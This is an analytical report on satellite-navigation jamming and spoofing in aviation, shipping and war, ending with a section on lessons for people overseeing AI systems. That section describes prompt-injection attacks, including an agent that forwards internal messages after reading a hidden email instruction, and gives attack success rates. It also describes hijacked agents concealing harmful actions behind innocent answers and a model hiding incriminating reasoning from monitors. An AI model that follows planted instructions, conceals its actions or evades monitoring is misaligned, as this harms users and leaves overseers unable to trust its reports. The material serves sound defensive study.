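Bulgarian officials changed their account over the following days. Ukrainska Pravda's *Bulgaria won't investigate GPS interference affecting von der Leyen's plane* (2025) reports that the government declined to investigate and that Prime Minister Rosen Zhelyazkov said such incidents happened daily. The Kremlin denied any involvement. On 4 September, Zhelyazkov told parliament there was no evidence of "prolonged interference or jamming", according to Euronews (2025). To Vima's *Bulgaria retracts claim of Russian GPS jamming on von der Leyen's flight* reports that he said the plane circled for five minutes and described partial interference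 of a kind common in densely populated areas. The Insider's *Bulgaria disputes reports of Russian GPS jamming during top EU official's flight* cites a local broadcaster's report that he called the claims of Russian involvement unfounded.

According to BTA's *PM Zhelyazkov Accuses Opposition of Distorting Von der Leyen Flight Incident*, Zhelyazkov said that the pilots lost the GPS signal on approach, told controllers and landed with the instrument landing system. Ground equipment had detected no jamming, but he did not rule out a problem on board and wanted the airline to check the aircraft's instruments.

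The transponder data are strong evidence against prolonged jamming, but weaker evidence against an interruption of a few seconds or a fault in a receiver that did not supply the transponder. A spoofed receiver can also report good quality, but a false position would probably have produced a visible jump in the track. The negative result from the ground equipment is weaker evidence, because terrain can block a signal from reaching a station even when an aircraft receives it.

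Geometry also makes a distant Russian transmitter unlikely. Crimea is about 750 kilometres from Plovdiv, much too far for an airliner at any normal height to receive a transmitter on the ground. An attacker would have needed one much closer, perhaps on a ship in the Black Sea, on an aircraft over it, or near the airport. Kaliningrad is within range of aircraft leaving Warsaw, and receivers can stay wrong long after an encounter, but in that case the transponder should have shown poor-quality position data or a false track earlier in the flight.

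Some experts quoted by Euronews supported the allegation of Russian spoofing, but the published evidence better fits a brief loss of signal or an onboard fault. Nobody has reported locating a transmitter, so there is almost no evidence that Russia targeted von der Leyen.

### The findings against Russia and North Korea

The evidence on the Baltic is much stronger, and it has led to formal findings under two treaties. ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service* sets out the radio rules. Article 45 of the ITU constitution requires all stations, "whatever their purpose", to operate without causing harmful interference to other members' services. The Radio Regulations forbid false or misleading signals and require a state to investigate promptly when it learns that one of its stations is disrupting a safety service.

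In March 2025 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board concluded that measurements had placed the source of the Baltic interference inside Russia. That July, according to the Board's minutes, Russia called operating the equipment a "forced measure" to protect nuclear power stations and transport from weapons guided by satellite navigation. It said the interference could end only when those threats did. At a meeting with Lithuania in March 2026, Russia added that military installations might be the cause and that a separate authority set their power and operating hours. ITU staff then told the Board that nobody disputed the source.

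Russia's admission largely settles who operated the transmitters, and it does not depend on measurements from the affected states. That makes it stronger evidence than the number of organisations that condemned Russia. The ITU relied on those states' measurements, and ICAO then cited the ITU's finding along with evidence from many of the same states, so the two findings share a source.

ICAO's procedure comes from Article 54(k) of the Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of civil aviation. ICAO's governing Council must report an infraction to the Assembly of all members if the state responsible fails to act within a reasonable time after being notified. The Council gave Russia and North Korea 30 days each to explain what they had done, and neither replied. ICAO announced that the Assembly condemned both states in separate resolutions on 3 October 2025.

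The Council had already called on North Korea in 2012, 2016 and 2024 to stop the interference. The daily averages are calculated from South Korea's evidence, which gives the number of aircraft affected in each period of interference.

| Period | Aircraft affected | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 13 March 2011 | 106 | 11 |
| 28 April to 13 May 2012 | 1,016 | 64 |
| 31 March to 5 April 2016 | 1,007 | 168 |
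| 18 days between March and June 2024 | 530 | 29 |
| 2 October 2024 to 14 February 2025 | 4,402 | 32 |

South Korea described the last period of interference as the largest and longest. It affected the most aircraft in total, but the number affected per day was a fifth of that in 2016. The interference stopped for years at a time, though nothing in the record connects the pauses to ICAO's decisions. The crews of five aircraft abandoned landings after terrain warnings in 2011 and 2012, more than a decade before such warnings became common in the Middle East.

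The resolution against Russia has not reduced the interference either. The share of flights affected in the six states' airspace had risen from about 7.5% in May 2024 to 27.4% in April 2025. In March 2026 the three Baltic states told the ITU that the interference had grown in scope and intensity, and that spoofing made up half of it in some areas. Russia agreed to meet Lithuania but said discussions among its ministries would take another three to six months.

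The Star's *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025) notes that Russia also failed to regain its seat on the ICAO Council. It links this to Russia's conduct since the invasion of Ukraine, so the result was not simply a penalty for jamming. ICAO has no policing powers.

### Self-protection, spillover and pressure

A state may jam satellite navigation to protect a power station from drones, and the signal may spill into a neighbour's airspace. Or the state may intend to disrupt the neighbour. An airliner's receiver gets much the same signal in either case.

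The power needed for defence makes spillover hard to avoid. The six states measured signals up to about 100,000 times as strong as the strongest genuine ones. Suppose a jammer achieves that ratio at 20 kilometres. Power falls with the square of distance, so at 400 kilometres the signal is 400 times weaker but still 250 times as strong as the genuine one. An airliner with a clear line of sight to the jammer will probably lose GPS, whether or not the jammer's operator considered that.

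Some evidence suggests that the interference in the Baltic is defensive. BB.LV's *Aircraft Leap of a Thousand Miles*, a summary of BBC reporting, notes that it affects Russian aviation too. The false positions also seem better suited to stopping drones than to attacking airliners. In a simulation by Romano and colleagues, an aircraft following false circular tracks crashed only if it took its heading from satellite navigation, as a cheap drone might, whereas an airliner has an independent heading source. The simulation used a simplified F-16 model, so it supports this reading only loosely.

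Interference with communications satellites is harder to explain as spillover, because whoever causes it has to point an antenna at a particular satellite. Sweden told the ITU that someone had disrupted one of its satellites for up to ten hours at a time, switching between types of signal in a way that required skill and resources. Measurements placed the sources in Kaliningrad and Crimea. Russia said military equipment might be responsible and complained that civilian satellites were serving a third state's military. This is much better evidence of targeting than an airliner losing GPS, but it does not show that Russia was also aiming at aircraft.

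Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "deliberate". The Baltic states call the interference deliberate because of its nature and persistence, while Russia denies deliberately trying to disrupt its neighbours' services. The ITU Board found that Russia had deliberately caused interference to protect its infrastructure. Russia can therefore be transmitting on purpose without meaning to harm a particular aircraft. Persistence is weak evidence of motive, since a long drone war would also produce persistent jamming. But after years of complaints, Russia knows what the signals do to civil aircraft, so it is responsible for accepting that risk even if it never meant to cause disruption.

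Investigators would need more specific evidence to show that an operator had targeted one ship or aircraft. A false track that followed the target's own movements would be good evidence, particularly if others nearby kept correct positions. If several appear to jump to the same airport, that suggests the operator was not targeting just one.

### Ships that falsify their own positions

At sea, investigators may be wrong even about whether interference occurred. A ship can appear in the wrong place on a map because its GNSS signal was spoofed, because its crew falsified its AIS data, or because someone else transmitted AIS messages in its name, as with faked warship tracks. Maritime reports often call all three "spoofing".

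The Strait of Hormuz in July 2026 shows how outside interference and deception by crews can overlap. After renewed Iranian attacks, the tracking company Windward reported that about 40% of traffic was "dark", meaning that ships had stopped broadcasting AIS. Another company, AXSMarine, reported that "AIS spoofing" had resumed on 9 July after largely subsiding for two weeks. The Maritime Executive's *Dark Transits of Hormuz and Spoofing Increase as Ships Avoid Omani Route* reports both findings but does not say who falsified the positions. Iran or another military could have been interfering with GNSS. Crews also had a strong reason to hide their ships, and a false position is less conspicuous than silence.

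A group of unrelated ships whose reported positions jump together to the same place has probably been affected by GNSS spoofing. One ship that reports a smooth, plausible track while a satellite image shows it somewhere else is more likely to be falsifying its own broadcast. But where interference is widespread, analysts may dismiss that ship's false track as another effect of the war. Counting the ship as a victim also exaggerates how much interference the state responsible has caused.

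### The case for naming states, and the case for the defence

Public attribution can force a state to explain itself. Estonia's regulator had seen interference increase since June 2023, and complaining to Russia directly did not help. The Baltic states then appealed jointly to the ITU, according to The Baltic Times' *GPS disruptions in Baltic states brought to attention of UN sec-gen*. Russia then defended itself in writing. Members of the ITU Board hoped that a public web page of cases would pressure the states responsible. The Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications' *ICAO condemns Russia for GNSS interference, undermining global aviation safety* (2025) likewise presents the ICAO resolution as a collective demand that Russia stop.

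Israel's case is the best evidence that complaints can work. Israel first told the ITU that it had found no source on its territory that matched its neighbours' complaints. After meetings with Jordan and Egypt in July 2025, it committed to transmitting only against imminent, verifiable threats to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes. Late that year the Board recorded that complaints had stopped and considered the cases resolved. A lull in fighting could also explain why the complaints stopped, and interference may have continued without being reported.

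Russia's legal defence rests on Article 48 of the ITU constitution, which leaves states free to run military radio installations. It also requires these installations to follow the rules against harmful interference "so far as possible". A government defending a nuclear power station against drones can argue that weaker jamming would not work, so some spillover is unavoidable. This argument has some force because a successful attack could kill many people, while airliners usually have other ways to navigate.

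The six states accept that a country may deny satellite navigation for its own defence, but only within its own territory. The ITU Board also rejected Russia's justification, on the grounds that a conflict between two nations does not cancel their duties to others. This is the better reading, because otherwise any state at war could shift part of the burden of its defence onto its neighbours' passengers without limit. Even on Russia's reading, the words "so far as possible" require it to show that it has reduced power, narrowed its beams or limited its hours. Russia says it has minimised the effects on civilian receivers, but the growing interference makes that hard to believe. Israel's 15-minute limit shows that restraint is possible in some wars, although such a short limit suits defence against missile attacks, which last minutes, better than defence against drones, which may arrive on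 any night.

The main argument against public attribution is practical. RNT Foundation's *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025) says it is useful to keep the issue before policymakers but acknowledges that censure has not changed Russia's behaviour. It adds that Finland and Sweden are reportedly strengthening their fibre networks for distributing time, which would reduce the harm from interference no matter who is transmitting. Accusations that collapse within days, such as the one over Plovdiv, also make it easier to dismiss well-supported ones.

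### What the crew needs to know

A crew has minutes to respond, while formal attribution of the Baltic interference came almost two years after Estonia noticed the increase. For most immediate decisions, the crew needs to know whether the position is wrong and whether its other equipment is affected, not which state is transmitting.

Crews still need to make some diagnosis, because switching to a second receiver helps only if the first has broken down. Pilots tend to suspect a broken instrument first. Georgia Tech's *When GPS Lies at Sea* reports that professional mariners interviewed by a researcher also found it hard to tell equipment failure from interference. Many had received cybersecurity training that dealt almost entirely with email phishing and USB drives, and their ships often had no clear procedure for false positions. Crews can quickly check by asking nearby ships or aircraft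 whether they have the same problem. If they do, the cause is probably external, though a lack of similar reports does not rule out spoofing.

The possibility that a crew is the target matters most near a hostile border or coast, where a false position could lead them into danger. The crew can guard against this without deciding who is responsible, by staying farther from the border and not correcting their course towards it based on GNSS alone.

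A crew's records can help others identify the source of the interference later. Ryan (2026), in *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*, reports that the US government's audit office found the FAA cannot detect all such threats in real time and can investigate only after someone reports an incident. If the crew notes the time, the last reliable position and the equipment affected, investigators can compare those details with other flights, even if the crew's explanation turns out to be wrong.

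## What happens when armed forces act on false positions?

Most spoofing signals that reach airline crews were meant for drones or missiles. Armed forces are the intended victims, and a false position can make them miss a target, lose an aircraft or mistake a harmless craft for an attacker. The evidence about military incidents is less reliable than the evidence in civil aviation. Some claims are established because independent kinds of evidence agree. Others are probable because the evidence favours them but leaves a serious alternative. Several are disputed because they depend on conflicting accounts from interested parties.

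### Guided weapons in Ukraine

A GPS-guided shell or bomb normally also carries a small inertial unit. If jamming cuts off GPS, the weapon navigates with the inertial unit alone, and its position error grows until it lands. Spoofing can instead guide the weapon precisely to the wrong place. Most of the published evidence from Ukraine concerns jamming.

Excalibur, a US artillery shell, lands within 10 metres of its aim point "in an unjammed environment", according to DOT&E (2014), the Pentagon's testing office. The Washington Post obtained confidential assessments of how Excalibur and other Western weapons performed under Russian jamming. Ukraine's military command wrote them between autumn 2023 and April 2024. The table combines these assessments with what Ukrainian officials told the newspaper.

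| Weapon | Reported performance | What its users did |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shell | Over 50% hits in early 2023, under 10% some months later | Largely stopped firing it |
| JDAM, a guidance kit for aircraft bombs | Fell within weeks of its introduction in February 2023 and reached a low in July, but over 60% hits for much of the year | Kept using it after an update in May |
| HIMARS rockets | Misses of 15 metres or more under jamming | Sometimes attacked the jammers first; asked for unguided cluster rockets as an alternative |
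| GBU-39, a small bomb dropped from aircraft | Nearly 90% hits | Kept using it |
| Storm Shadow cruise missile | Less affected, because it has two other navigation systems | Kept using it |

Jamming made some of these weapons less accurate. The United States stopped supplying Excalibur, and the JDAM's manufacturer delivered an update. *Jamming JDAM*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, describes leaked US documents that also point to Russian jamming.

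The exact percentages are less certain because observers did not see where many of the Excalibur shells landed, and crews fired far fewer of them later in the period. The officials who discussed the assessments also wanted to draw attention to Ukraine's needs, which gave them a reason to stress the failures. Jamming is probably the main cause of Excalibur's decline, but guided shells from other countries, including some that do not use GPS, also became less effective for reasons nobody has explained.

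Some JDAM bombs missed by as little as 20 metres and others by about 1.2 kilometres. The US Air Force puts the error of a JDAM that loses GPS at about 30 metres, if the aircraft gives the bomb a good starting position. A miss of a kilometre therefore suggests a problem beyond losing GPS during the fall. Russian jammers also disrupted the navigation of Ukrainian aircraft, so some aircraft may have given their bombs a wrong starting position. Spoofing or an ordinary fault could also explain the largest misses.

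### Did Ukrainian crews give up on the weapons too soon?

Ukrainian gunners had largely stopped using Excalibur before the United States stopped supplying it. At a hit rate of 50%, a crew needs two shells on average for each hit, and at 10% it needs ten. Each shell also requires time-consuming calculations and programming that an ordinary one does not. This extra work became hard to justify once a shell would probably miss, so abandoning Excalibur looks like calibrated distrust.

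Gunners have an advantage over airline crews because they can sometimes see whether the equipment was right. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said of soldiers given a new weapon that "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside". A weapon that hits 10% of the time has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of missing three times in a row, while one that hits half the time has about a 13% chance (0.5³). Discarding a weapon after three misses therefore quickly eliminates most bad ones, along with an occasional useful one. But a unit that stops firing a weapon may not notice when an update fixes the problem or the enemy moves the jammer.

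Ukrainian forces rejected some guided weapons but kept the updated JDAM and the GBU-39, which is the best evidence that their distrust was calibrated. They also had reason to trust HIMARS more against some targets than others, since a 10-metre error puts a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge into the water but may matter little against a large depot. This may be why one official called the system "completely ineffective" while Kyiv still considered its rockets effective.

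Some disuse is still possible, because Excalibur might have worked well in places without jamming, but no published figures separate those places from the rest. The assessments end in April 2024, and Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked to become less effective within a year, so the table is a poor guide to their current performance.

### What happens with nobody aboard?

Nobody can switch a shell in flight, or a drone that has lost its radio link, to another source of navigation. Romano and colleagues simulated how moving false positions affect an uncrewed aircraft. The autopilot began to use false data when the aircraft crossed a set line, and the researchers varied whether the position, velocity, heading and altitude came from the false signal.

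Every crash on a circular or polygonal false track involved a heading calculated from the satellite positions, which is simply the direction from one reported position to the next. One of the false circles had a radius of 5,000 feet and a speed of 500 feet per second, so the calculated heading turned at a rate of

500 / 5,000 = 0.1 radians per second ≈ 5.7 degrees per second

and came full circle every 63 seconds, whatever the aircraft was really doing. The autopilot's corrections changed the real heading but not the reported one, so nothing told it to stop correcting. For this circle, the location of the false track did not determine whether the aircraft crashed, only how soon, with times from 56 to 207 seconds. Most crashes on circular tracks were stalls.

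These times do not apply to real drones, because the researchers raised the speeds of the false tracks to suit their F-16 model. Their autopilot also lacked the sensor cross-checks that a well-designed drone would have. An independent heading source does not keep real drones on course, but it probably protects them from this kind of crash, although the simulations do not prove it.

A human pilot can sometimes break the cycle by turning to another source, as the business jet crew over Iraq did in 2023 when they asked controllers for headings after their autopilot began turning. But the student pilots in Florida took 47 seconds on average just to react to an anomaly, so a pilot who had only the false heading would have little time to find another source.

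### The drone that Iran captured in 2011

Iran captured a US RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone, and displayed it almost intact in December 2011. Iran's claim that it brought the drone down by spoofing is disputed.

The detailed version comes from one unnamed Iranian engineer, interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The engineer said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot, and then sent false GPS positions so that it landed near Kashmar, about 225 kilometres inside Iran, as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. If this is true, the drone's human operators had already been cut off when the false positions misdirected its autopilot.

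The engineer attributed the damage to the drone's underside to a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two places. The damage fits that account, but it also fits the US explanation of a rough landing after a malfunction. The engineer worked for one of many teams studying the captured drone and may not have witnessed the capture.

Military GPS receivers normally use an encrypted signal, which a forger cannot generate without the key. An attacker could try jamming that signal, hoping the receiver switches to the civil one, or rebroadcast genuine signals with a delay. The engineer claimed that Iran had overcome the protection but gave no method that outsiders could check.

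Iran's first accounts also conflicted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011), some early reports said Iranian forces had shot the drone down, while an official quoted by another agency said an electronic warfare unit had taken control of it. A senior US official called the spoofing claim "ludicrous" in Fox News' *Iran hijacked spy drone with GPS hack*, but Washington had an obvious reason to deny such a weakness. *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer* (Owano, 2011) reports that people familiar with GPS considered the technique possible but would not bet on it, which is still a fair assessment of the published evidence.

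### Warships that never left port

On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. Witnesses and a live webcam showed that both ships were still in port at Odesa, Ukraine. Someone had fabricated the AIS messages, which did not require deceiving a GNSS receiver.

Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* places the case in a longer series. The analyst, Bjorn Bergman, found a pattern in the messages behind some earlier false tracks of Swedish warships and searched a worldwide database for it. Nearly 100 naval vessels had matching tracks between August 2020 and July 2021. Using satellite images taken when the ships supposedly passed, Bergman confirmed false positions for 15 vessels from seven countries. The other matching tracks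 are probably false too.

No one has established who made the tracks. RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender* treats Russia as responsible and suggests the motive was either mischief or an attempt to build up evidence of hostile intent. A Danish naval analyst told Euronews that the tracks were probably a signal to the Royal Navy. Most of the suspicious incursions were by NATO and allied ships into waters that Russia controls or claims, which fits both explanations. But a few tracks showed Russian warships in Ukrainian and Polish waters. Bergman also told the BBC, in *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*, that he did not know how the false data had entered the databases.

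Four days after the false voyage, HMS Defender actually sailed through the disputed waters off Crimea. Russia said its forces had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. The destroyer was broadcasting AIS, and its track showed a steady course about 1.8 nautical miles inside the disputed zone. Global Fishing Watch points out that without those broadcasts, a false track could have shown the ship closer to shore or manoeuvring aggressively. Nearby commanders could have checked such a track by radar, but politicians and the public could not have done so while they were deciding whom to believe.

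### Did interference send drones into the Baltic states?

Ukrainian drones attacking Russian ports on the Baltic repeatedly entered neighbouring countries in 2026. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 entries into Estonian airspace on 12 days, with six drones falling in Estonia, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). One hit a power station chimney in March.

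Interference could cause this even if nobody is aiming at Estonia and the transmitter's operator doesn't know the drone's route. Suppose a drone is flying north through Russia, 30 kilometres east of the border, when a false signal shifts its reported position 40 kilometres further east. A drone holding its planned track would correct to the west, as a ship's autopilot does, and end up 10 kilometres across the border.

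The public argument runs together several claims, and the evidence for them differs.

| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the stray drones were Ukrainian | Ukraine and the Baltic states confirmed this in most cases | Established |
| Ukraine did not mean them to enter | Ukraine denies it, the wreckage does not contradict the denial, and few of the thousands of drones strayed | Probable |
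| Russian interference diverted many of them | Russia jams and spoofs heavily nearby, but nobody has published a drone's flight data | Probable |
| Russia deliberately steered them into its neighbours | Ukraine says it has intelligence but has not published it | Disputed |
| The Baltic states opened their airspace for attacks | Russia says it has documented the flights; the Baltic states deny giving permission | Disputed, with no published evidence of permission |

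Specialists and officials have often been more careful than the headlines. In March, Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński (2026) wrote in *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* that Russian electronic warfare had probably diverted the drones. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) presents this as fact in its headline. In December, Herem still listed route-setting mistakes as a possible cause and had no confirmed explanation for a drone that reached Estonia on 11 November after crossing Lithuania and Latvia.

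Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) reports another explanation from a Swedish military source, who said Ukraine deliberately flew its drones close to the border because Russia would hesitate to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denied this. Even if the source is right, interference may still have caused the crossings, since a small navigation error could take a drone near the border across it. Direction finding could show where a false signal came from, but only data from the drone would show that it had followed the signal.

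Governments on both sides have used interference as an excuse. After about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Belarus said that electronic warfare had sent drones off course, while Poland called the incursion deliberate. Whether interference played any part is also disputed.

The drone flights had military and political consequences before their cause was explained. On 19 May 2026 a NATO jet shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia, the first time the alliance's Baltic air mission had fired a missile in its defence since 2004. Latvia's defence minister and prime minister both left office after drones flew deep into the country unopposed. Russia treats the flights as evidence of complicity, and its foreign ministry said in November that they "come close to triggering open war", as quoted in Meduza's *Russia protests Estonia’s planned land border closure* (2026).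 A week later, a deputy foreign minister said that Russia's military planning would take Estonia's actions into account, according to Xinhua's *Russia to factor Estonia's "hostile actions" into military planning* (2026). A possible error in a drone's navigation system has therefore become part of a dispute between nuclear-armed powers.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Interference affected ships in the strait before the war with Iran, including for several hours in May 2025. It became far more intense after the fighting began on 28 February 2026. On 11 March JMIC (2026), a naval information centre for merchant shipping, reported more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours, affecting several hundred vessels. It is established that heavy interference took place, but it is less clear who caused it, because Iran, the United States and the Gulf states all had reasons to disrupt the navigation of incoming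 drones and missiles.

Some false positions looked more dangerous than the familiar jumps to an airport. On 10 March, ships off Ras Al Khaimah in the United Arab Emirates appeared to be heading in straight lines for the strait. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the tracking company MarineTraffic replayed the data and found that the tracks contradicted the ships' reported headings. Iran had closed the strait that month and was attacking merchant ships, so a false track like this could make a stationary ship appear to be defying the closure.

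JMIC gave crews much the same advice as INTERTANKO, and also told them to verify the identity of anyone making an unusual radio call. For the eastern Mediterranean, where ships also reported false positions near naval groups, it recommended staying 30 nautical miles from all naval units because of the "high risk of misidentification". This advice is hard to follow because an officer may not detect a warship until it is already within that distance. The curvature of the Earth usually hides a frigate from a merchant ship's radar until the two are little more than 20 nautical miles apart, and warships often do not broadcast AIS.

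In September, JMIC (2026) warned that Iranian attacks, radio calls and pressure to change route continued, particularly for ships with AIS on. A ship with AIS off is harder to find, but it is also harder for other ships to avoid. It loses a way of showing that it is a merchant vessel on a steady course, the kind of protection HMS Defender had from its broadcasts.

None of the advisories attributes a strike to a false position, so mistaken attacks are plausible but unconfirmed in this war. Naval crews can also check AIS against radar. But when false tracks are this numerous, even rare mistakes matter. If crews mistook one disruption in 10,000 for a hostile act, a rate invented for illustration, 600 disruptions a day would produce such a mistake about every 17 days.

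People can make this mistake even with good data. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the same strait, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members under pressure reported that it was descending towards them. Spoofing would give a crew that already feared an attack a false track that seemed to confirm it.

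### What secrecy and propaganda leave out

The public learns about each military case from someone with an interest in it. Ukrainian officials discussed their confidential weapons assessments with a newspaper while seeking upgrades, and Iran announced its drone capture during a confrontation with Washington. Within hours of the first drone crashes of March 2026, Russian outlets had turned them into a story about the Baltic states opening their airspace, according to *Hot Report April 3* (2026) from BECID, a disinformation research centre. Investigators could not have established the cause that quickly.

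Successful spoofing is especially likely to stay secret. A force that has deceived an enemy's weapon wants the enemy to keep using it, and the victim does not want to reveal the weakness. Public cases are therefore more likely to involve wreckage, a foreign government or a leak, and they cannot show how often spoofing works. Governments also say little about harm from their own jamming, though some details became public because of the New Mexico crash.

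In the Gulf, even the count of affected ships became less reliable as the war continued. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) found in August that reports of interference were below their March peak and that physical attacks were now the greater concern. But AIS-detected traffic was also about 90% below its prewar level, so fewer crews were there to report anything. By October, most attacked ships were not reporting even the attacks to UKMTO, according to *Fog of War Deepens in Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026). UKMTO counted 254 passages through the strait in one week, but AIS showed only 42 of them. The other 212 came from US figures that outsiders could not verify.

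## Which lessons carry over to people overseeing AI systems?

A language model can work as designed and still mislead its user if an adversary has shaped the documents, web pages, sensor feeds or intelligence reports it works from. The user is then much like a crew given a false GPS position. Navigation incidents suggest six lessons for such users, though the evidence from AI systems in 2025 and 2026 supports some much better than others.

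The closest counterpart to spoofing is a planted falsehood. If someone forges a shipping record and a model summarises it accurately, the model has made no error, just as a spoofed receiver solves its equations correctly. Most research instead deals with prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in material that the model should treat only as information. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) traces this weakness to the way a model takes in text. The developer's rules, the user's request and the retrieved document all arrive as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and nothing in the sequence separates commands from data.

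The attack matters most for agents, models that can act through other software, for example by sending email or running code. *System Card* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Fable 5.1, gives an example. An email contains a hidden request for a month of internal messages, and an agent that is only supposed to summarise the inbox forwards them. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

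An instruction planted for an AI agent resembles a spoofed navigation signal, but most false signals reach airliners as a by-product of war, whereas someone who plants an instruction wants the agent to follow it and has good reason to hide it. The slow drift in the 2013 yacht test is therefore a better comparison than the sudden jumps over Iraq.

Such attacks now happen outside laboratories. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for them. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites the security company Check Point, whose detections rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts it observed. These figures include attacks that failed and omit any that went undetected.

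### How often do planted instructions work?

The security company Gray Swan worked with several AI developers and government institutes to test this in a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and every model was vulnerable. The participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers seldom know that much, so the researchers treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

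Newer models do better on many tests. The table adds results from September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| OpenAI's automated attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| The same | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
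| Fixed set of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% with one attempt, 1.0% within 15 |
| Trained attacker, coding tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios |
| The same, with a filter on incoming content | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.05% of attempts, and at least once in 18 of 40 scenarios |

The result for Fable 5.1 varies almost a hundredfold with the test, and the ranking of models changes too. Another Claude model, Opus 5, did worse than Fable 5.1 on the fixed set, but the trained attacker succeeded against it less often, in 2.68% of attempts without the filter. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Training on more attacks may not help either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which doing so left agents easier to hijack,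 and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that percentages like these are not the probability of a breach in real use. The tests also cover only planted instructions. None measures how often a model passes on a planted falsehood, which contains no command for a filter to find.

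### Stated confidence does not vouch for the input

A spoofed receiver can report high integrity along with a false position, because its self-check only tests whether the signals are consistent with one another. An AI system's stated confidence has the same limit, since it may reflect how clearly the documents support an answer even when those documents are forged.

In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal summary. Dziemian and colleagues show that attackers can often make an agent take a harmful action and still give an innocent-looking answer. But they can't estimate what share of all attacks would stay hidden, because concealment was usually a condition of success.

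People also give weight to a system's general reputation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. The researchers see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That interpretation is reasonable for ordinary errors, but tests on accurate data are little evidence of how a system performs when it receives false data, and an officer who relies on the test record could be badly misled.

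A spoofed receiver gives a wrong position, but a hijacked model may also give a plausible false account of its actions when a user asks for an explanation. Reading the model's written reasoning only partly solves this problem. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

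### A second model may share the first one's input

Two electronic charts on a ship's bridge show the same false position when the same receiver feeds both. A second model checking a summary has the same weakness if it works from the same documents as the first. Choosing a model from another developer helps less than one might expect, because Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Participants could copy a strategy from one model to the next, which may exaggerate how easily attacks transfer, although real attackers can also reuse strategies.

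A better check uses information the attacker did not supply. Anthropic describes two layers of defence in its coding tool, Claude Code. One scans incoming content for planted instructions. The other compares the action the agent is about to take with what the user asked for, so it doesn't depend entirely on the suspect content. It would not catch a false fact if the agent's action still matched the request, such as when the user asks for a summary and the agent repeats the false fact in it.

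Independence is harder to establish for documents than for instruments. Radar measures the distance to a coast with its own pulses, so an officer knows that the measurement doesn't depend on GPS. Three news reports may look independent but all repeat one forged statement, much as three companies analysed the MSC Antonia grounding using the same broadcasts from the ship. However, an analyst often has time to trace each report to its origin, which a pilot does not.

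### Approval requests wear out the reviewer

False terrain warnings led some pilots to respond more slowly or switch the system off. A similar problem affects people who have to approve an agent's actions one at a time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue.

The best data come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which defends the company's decision to replace most requests for permission to run a command or take a similar step with an automated check. Users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of inattention by itself, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Users may also reject a plan they consider safe because they want something different.

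A controlled experiment is more informative. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

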